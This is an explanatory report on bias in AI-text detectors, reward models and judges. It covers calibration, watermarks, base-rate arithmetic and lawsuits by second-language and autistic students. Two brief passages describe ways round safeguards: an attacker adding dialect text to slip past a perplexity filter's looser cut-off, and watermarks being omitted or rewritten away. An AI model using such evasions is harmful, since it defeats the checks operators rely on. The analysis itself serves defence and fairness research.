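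Neither rule narrows the gap between groups once a text is long enough to judge. Janga and Zhan didn't test text by second-language writers, and they advise calibrating and testing separately for such groups.

### Training on more kinds of human writing

Retraining can give a detector information that changing its cut-off cannot. It is unclear whether retraining also helps with kinds of writing left out of the training data, since it did in Pangram's tests but not in Smirnov's experiments. Pangram's much larger and more varied collection may explain the difference.

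MELD is built to recognise several kinds of human writing. During training, it learns eight reference points for human prose and one for each family of AI models. It scores each token by how much closer the token is to an AI family's point than to the nearest human one. A legal clause and an informal message can therefore both count as human without resembling each other.

At a cut-off meant to flag 1% of human text, MELD flagged between 0.0% and 1.9% across types of writing that included scientific prose, peer reviews and news. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of texts made up mostly of lists, such as bibliographies. But these rates aren't broken down by group of writers, and Li and colleagues say the cut-off needs resetting on representative human writing whenever the detector is used on a new population.

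MELD's scoring method could still harm formulaic writers. A document's score is the average over the most AI-like quarter of its tokens. This helps the detector find an AI passage inside a human essay, but a human text with many stock phrases could get a high score from those phrases alone. The low false-positive rates for scientific prose suggest that training has limited this problem in that genre.

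Developers can also remove differences unrelated to wording, such as formatting. Li and colleagues put human scientific passages into eight formats, including headings, lists and tables. In the worst format, one trained detector flagged 7.7% of them at a cut-off meant to flag 1%. After software removed the formatting, it flagged 0.8%. This takes very little work and protects people who use headings and bullet points, but it doesn't help those whose sentences look typical.

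Developers could choose which human texts to add by measuring typicality before anyone complains. Smirnov used a typicality measure, constructed without the detectors, to predict the order in which they would over-flag seven groups of writing, and the predicted order almost matched the actual one (a rank correlation of 0.986). A group with highly typical prose and few training examples would be an obvious priority. However, collecting its writing takes time and requires consent, and speakers of less common languages may have to wait longest.

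### Correcting reward models and judges

Developers can retrain a grader on pairs of answers that differ mainly in the feature it overvalues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model exaggerate one feature of an answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then added pairs to the training data, always labelling the exaggerated version as worse.

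Reward models differed from the majority of human raters on 39.4% of such pairs before retraining and 32.5% afterwards. The average difference between how often the models and the raters chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the models stayed competitive on a general benchmark.

Other corrections don't require retraining. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons in a reward model whose activity rose or fell with five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. When the model scored new answers, they set the activity of each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median value.

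They compared their method with two corrections for length on a benchmark that separates cases by style. The table gives one reward model's accuracy in per cent. The overall figure also includes a middle category.

| Correction | Better answer has more styling | Better answer has less styling | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
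| Adjustment estimated by regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Editing neurons | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The regression method left overall accuracy unchanged, but it made the reward model much better at recognising good plain answers and much worse at recognising good elaborate ones. Neuron editing avoided that trade-off on this model largely because it changed so little. On a second reward model, neuron editing raised accuracy for good plain answers from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered it for good elaborate ones from 86.7% to 86.2%.

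Neither study tested dialect or second-language writing, and the methods would need changes before they could be used for it. Always labelling the exaggerated version as worse makes sense for padding or flattery, but always labelling the standard English version as worse would teach the reward model to prefer African American English (AAE). To teach it to treat the two equally, developers would have to label each version as better in half of the pairs. They would also need pairs in which both answers are in AAE and one is better, so that the model learns to judge quality within the dialect.

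Dialect-balanced training data would have to come from people who speak the dialect, because a reward model trained on machine-translated examples might learn to accept odd translations without becoming fairer to real speakers. The 13 sets of training data examined in *Rejected Dialects* contained too little AAE to show whether more of it helps. Balancing the data for AAE also wouldn't necessarily help Singlish speakers or second-language writers.

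Controlling a judge for likelihood is more direct:

corrected score = score + b × log perplexity

The correction adds back the b points that the judge takes off for each unit of log perplexity when quality is equal. Clear writing is often more predictable, so the correction can favor a muddled answer over a clear one. Suppose a judge gives a coherent answer 7.0 and a muddled one 6.5, and their log perplexities are 2.5 and 4.0. If b is 0.5, the corrected scores are 8.25 and 8.5, so the muddled answer wins. To avoid this, developers would have to estimate b from answers that people rate as equally good. Even then, the correction would put writers at a disadvantage if their prose is predictable because it is clear.

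Raising a perplexity filter's cut-off for dialect or mixed-language messages would block fewer harmless ones, but an attacker could add such text to a prompt to qualify for the higher cut-off. Sending flagged messages to a second check instead would take operator time and computing power, but wouldn't automatically penalise the user.

### Watermarks and writing records

Watermark detection doesn't depend on how typical a text is. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position. The AI model slightly favours green tokens, and anyone with the key can count them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in any human text should be green by chance, including texts by lawyers and language learners.

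By chance, fewer than one in 50,000 human texts of 200 tokens would have at least 130 green tokens. About 4% of 40-token human texts would have at least 26, the same proportion, so watermarks also work poorly on short texts. Janga and Zhan cite a warning from an analysis of SynthID-Text, Google's watermarking system, that the usual bell-curve approximation may fail for short texts. In the 40-token example, the approximation would give a false positive rate of about 3% instead of 4%.

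Predictability still matters in two ways. When only one next token makes sense, the model has no green alternative to choose, so formulaic AI text carries a weaker mark. Repetition can also distort the count of green tokens in human text, because a stock phrase may produce the same ones every time it appears, so a careful test counts each repeated phrase once.

The larger gap in watermark detection is AI text with no watermark. Janga and Zhan applied a green-token test to AI text generated without a watermark, and it flagged that text no more often than human text at any length. Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave out the watermarking step, and heavy rewriting can remove a watermark. An institution needs to know what share of the AI text it receives still carries a detectable watermark. That share depends on the models and tools its writers use.

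For the same reason, a watermark test can't prove that a writer didn't use AI. Suppose AI wrote 20% of the essays a university receives, 60% of those carry a detectable mark, and no human essay does. An essay without a detectable mark still has a 9% chance of being AI-written. That is less than half the original 20%, but a student already under suspicion would remain under suspicion.

A mark also shows only that a model produced some of the wording. Where the rules allow it, second-language writers could use AI to translate or polish their own work and submit marked text as a result. The test would correctly detect the model's involvement, but a reader who took the mark as proof of cheating would misjudge the writer.

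Provenance records provide evidence of how a document was produced. A signed record attached to a file can identify the program that created it, but the record is easily lost when someone copies the text into another document. A version history can show an essay growing over several days, which supports the writer's account better than any style score. It still isn't conclusive, because someone can retype an AI essay in stages.

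Not everyone has such a history. People who draft on paper, dictate or paste finished text from another program may leave only a single large insertion, which looks just like pasted AI text. If institutions treat a missing history as suspicious, the burden moves from people with typical prose to people whose working habits leave few traces, including some who dictate because of a disability.

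## From a detector score to an accusation

A flag describes a text. To accuse its writer, an institution also needs to know how common AI use is among the writers it is judging and how often the detector flags honest work by people who write like the accused, neither of which it can learn from the essay.

### What a score leaves out

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a late-2022 test in which a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from a book by the science blogger Janelle Shane. Shane had written the passage without AI and published the book in 2019, so the real chance was close to zero. The detector calculated its percentage from the words alone. A trained classifier's score also depends on the mix of human and AI texts in its training data. That mix may be half and half, whereas AI might have written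 one essay in ten in a particular class.

Counting gives a better estimate. Suppose two groups of students each submit 1,000 essays. In each group, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector flags 90 of those 100. The groups differ only in their false positive rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 10% |
| AI essays flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Honest essays flagged | 9 | 90 |
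| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 50% |

The same calculation works for other figures if written with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Before any test, the odds that AI wrote an essay are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by 90 in group A, making them 10 to 1, and by 9 in group B, making them even. The odds for one student depend on the false positive rate for that student's own writing rather than the group average. If the detector flags a third of what an honest student writes, a flag on that student's essay is right only about 23% of the time.

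The share of essays that contain AI text matters just as much. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If the same shares applied to essays, the proportion of flags that are correct would rise from 74% to 92% at a false positive rate of 1%, and from 22% to 55% at a rate of 10%. The paper also mentions a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments. This is reassuring, but a true false positive rate of nearly 2% could still produce the same result.

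### Agreement and repetition

An accuser may run a flagged essay through a second detector for confirmation. Suppose that in group B, the second detector also flags 81 of the 90 AI essays the first one caught. If the two detectors' false positives are independent, the second repeats only 9 of the first's 90 false flags, and 90% of the essays flagged by both are AI essays. If it repeats half of the false flags, only 64% of the essays flagged by both are AI essays.

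Detectors that share a base model, training texts or a reliance on predictability are unlikely to make independent errors. In a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, far more than independent errors would produce. People can also run several detectors and mention only the result that suits them, whether they are accusing a student or defending one.

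Testing the same student repeatedly also raises the risk of a false accusation. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one flag if the errors are independent. If the errors depend on writing style, the flags concentrate on fewer students. Across 1,000 honest students with 40 essays each, a 1% rate produces 400 false flags. All 400 could fall on 20 students whose style triggers the detector half the time, giving each about 20 flags. A university might take 20 flags as proof of habitual cheating, even though the student's style caused all of them.

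### Who reports false accusations

The main figures on false accusations come from *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,045 US teenagers aged 13 to 18 for the non-profit Common Sense Media. Ten per cent said that at least one teacher had flagged their work as AI-generated when it wasn't. The share was 20% for Black teenagers, 10% for Latino teenagers and 7% for white teenagers.

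Nobody checked these accounts, and some teenagers may have used AI and denied it. The share affected is also slightly unclear. The text gives the 10% as a share of all teenagers, but according to a note to the chart by race, the question covered only 771 of them. If the 10% also comes from those 771, the share of all teenagers could be nearer 7%.

About 70% of the teenagers whose work a teacher had flagged said that someone had submitted it to a detector, while 27% said nobody had. For the 70%, the survey doesn't show whether the software raised the suspicion or a teacher used the software to support an existing suspicion.

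Madden and colleagues suggest that detectors, and teachers' use of them, may be worsening racial disparities in school discipline. Most open detectors flagged Black students' essays less often than white students', so biased software is not the obvious explanation. Even a detector with equal error rates would lead to unequal accusations if teachers checked one group's work more often. Black teenagers were also more likely than white teenagers to say a teacher had asked them to use AI for help with writing, editing or organising their thoughts (27% against 11%), so some disputes may have been about how much help was allowed.

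These figures are more than two years old. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of US teenagers use AI for schoolwork, compared with 40% in the 2024 survey, but gives no new figure for false accusations.

The evidence on autistic writers consists only of individual accounts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions a professor falsely accused of using AI to write emails. It also cites two writers who ran their own work through several detectors and found far more false positives than the vendors report. People who suspect a problem are more likely to run such tests, so the results can't establish a false positive rate for autistic writers in general.

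### Suspicion without a detector

Some instructors who suspect a student of using a chatbot ask a chatbot the same question and compare its answer with the student's. A close resemblance is evidence only if honest students' answers resemble the chatbot's less closely. Two competent answers to a technical question will share terms and conclusions, so the instructor should also compare the chatbot's answer with those of other students.

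A lawsuit against the University of Michigan describes a weaker version of this test. According to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), the student alleges that the instructor gave her outline to an AI and treated the result's similarity to her essay as proof. Any essay written from that outline would probably have been similar. GradPilot sells help with student essays, so it has an interest in the subject, but it gives docket numbers for the cases it lists.

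### Universities, editors and vendors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. According to Do, the university had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the previous year, and the company's stated false positive rate of about 1% implied about 750 false flags. That is an estimate, not a count of students wrongly accused.

GradPilot lists the University of Waterloo, Michigan State and Yale among the universities that have since disabled detectors or given them less weight. Michigan State's guidance treats a detector's output as a possible indicator that should never be the only basis for a finding. Other institutions kept their detectors. At the University at Buffalo, more than 1,100 people signed a petition in 2025 to disable Turnitin's. Education Week (2024) reported that 68% of 460 US public school teachers used a detector regularly.

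Editors face a different problem, because they have to reject most submissions anyway. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily stopped accepting them. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told NPR that he doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors himself but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He added, "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." An ordinary rejection protects the writer's reputation, but it doesn't mention the detector, so a writer who was falsely flagged can't contest it.

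A prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, that several detectors had flagged a writing sample, then hired someone else. The client told NPR that they chose based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to look human, so even an accusation without a formal penalty can make someone's writing worse. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the atmosphere around detectors to "witch hunts".

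Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that its detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts. But buyers can't rely on every vendor's claims. In August 2025, according to GradPilot, the US Federal Trade Commission barred a company called Workado from making unsupported claims about a detector. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission put it at about 53%.

### Cases brought by second-language and disabled students

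| Student | Basis of the suspicion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Orion Newby, Adelphi University, autistic | Turnitin score of 100% and the professor's judgement | Court annulled the finding in January 2026 |
| Haishan Yang, University of Minnesota, from China | Examiners' judgement and comparison with AI answers | Federal suit dismissed in October 2025; expulsion upheld in February 2026 |
| Thierry Rignol, Yale, from France | Unusually long answers, GPTZero and similarity to ChatGPT's answers | Injunction denied in May 2025; pending in June 2026 |
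| "Jane Doe", University of Michigan, with OCD and an anxiety disorder | Instructors' judgement | Injunction denied in May 2026; pending in June 2026 |

Of these cases, only Newby's succeeded. According to Newsday, Adelphi considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, while Newby said its style reflected his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York trial court ordered the university to clear his record. The judge found that an email from the professor had undermined the accusation, that the university had ignored the other two detector results, and that the same official had decided both the case and the appeal. The judge did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or on whether Newby had used AI.

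The Minnesota case provides little evidence about detectors. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The panel instead trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony. The appeal court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the panel's decision and whether the process was fair. Nobody measured how often such graders mistake honest students' work for AI writing.

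The other two suits allege discrimination, and neither had reached a final ruling by June 2026. Rignol argues that GPTZero is unreliable for non-native speakers. *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* (Steele, 2025) reported that the judge had paused the exchange of evidence while considering Yale's request to dismiss the case. The Michigan student says instructors mistook symptoms of a disability for signs of AI, according to The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*. In July 2026, Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reported that she can't sue under a pseudonym, which may discourage other students from disclosing a disability in court.

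As of June 2026, GradPilot had found no US ruling that a detector is itself unlawful. Most disputes never reach a court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) describes a student at the University of Houston-Downtown who overturned an F through an appeal.

### The withdrawn federal guidance

In November 2024 the civil rights office of the US Department of Education published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its first example describes a teacher using a free AI detector that has a low error rate for native English speakers and a high one for non-native speakers. The detector flags the only two English learners in the class, neither of whom used AI, and the teacher fails both. A parent appeals, but the principal trusts the detector. The office wrote that it would probably have reason to investigate a complaint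 about this under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes.

The guidance has no example of a detector that misjudges a disabled student's prose. Its closest example is exam-monitoring software that mistakes eye movements caused by a vision impairment for cheating.

The department has since rescinded the guidance and keeps it online only as a historical document. The guidance never had the force of law. Even under it, a reason to investigate was not a finding of discrimination. The civil rights laws it interpreted remain in force, as the Legal Defense Fund's *Offline Doesn't Mean Off the Books* points out, and courts may still find withdrawn guidance persuasive. Students can still file complaints, but they can no longer cite the example as the department's current position.

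### Should a flag start a conversation?

Do, who runs an education technology company, argues that a flag can justify a closer look but never a verdict. The case for this is that teachers still accuse students on their own suspicions when a detector is switched off, and their error rates are usually unknown. In group A, where 91% of flags are right, ignoring them would overlook good evidence. Asking a student privately how they wrote an essay also does far less harm than charging them with misconduct.

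Opponents can reply that such a conversation is rarely neutral. A student who knows about the score has to disprove it, and a teacher who has seen "100%" may mistake ordinary nervousness for guilt. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, whereas a detector provides no evidence that anyone can check. The policy would also summon 90 honest students in group B, ten times as many as in group A.

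Whether a detector's flag justifies questioning a student depends on the detector's measured error rates. A flag is a reasonable ground for asking questions if the detector has a very low false positive rate on writing similar to the student's. If nobody has tested the detector on similar writers, the institution doesn't know how often it wrongly flags them, so the score isn't a good reason to question the student.

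### Drafts, files and oral questioning

Drafts and version histories can help the accused. GradPilot describes a student at the University of California, Davis, whose Google Docs edit history helped clear them after GPTZero flagged their work in 2023. A lack of drafts or version history proves much less, since some people write on paper or dictate.

A dispute over files can also lead to a separate charge. Yale says Rignol ignored requests for the original document behind his exam PDF, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*. At a hearing quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026), a judge asked whether a cooperative person would have simply explained that he had used Pages instead of Word. Rignol says his year-long suspension was for misleading the Honor Committee, according to Government Technology.

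Oral questioning tests whether students understand their essays, not whether they wrote them. Someone can study an AI essay before the meeting, and an honest student can forget the details or freeze. Suppose 60% of students who submitted AI essays and 5% of honest students fail the questioning. For a flagged student in group B, failing raises the chance of AI use from 50% to 92%. If anxiety or limited spoken English makes 30% of honest students fail, the chance rises to only 67%.

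The students most at risk from this error include second-language writers who write better than they speak, and some autistic or anxious students. An examiner can reduce the risk by sending questions in advance, accepting written answers and letting the student bring an adviser. Adelphi's student code promised an adviser at disciplinary meetings, but the court found that the university had not given Newby the chance to consult one.
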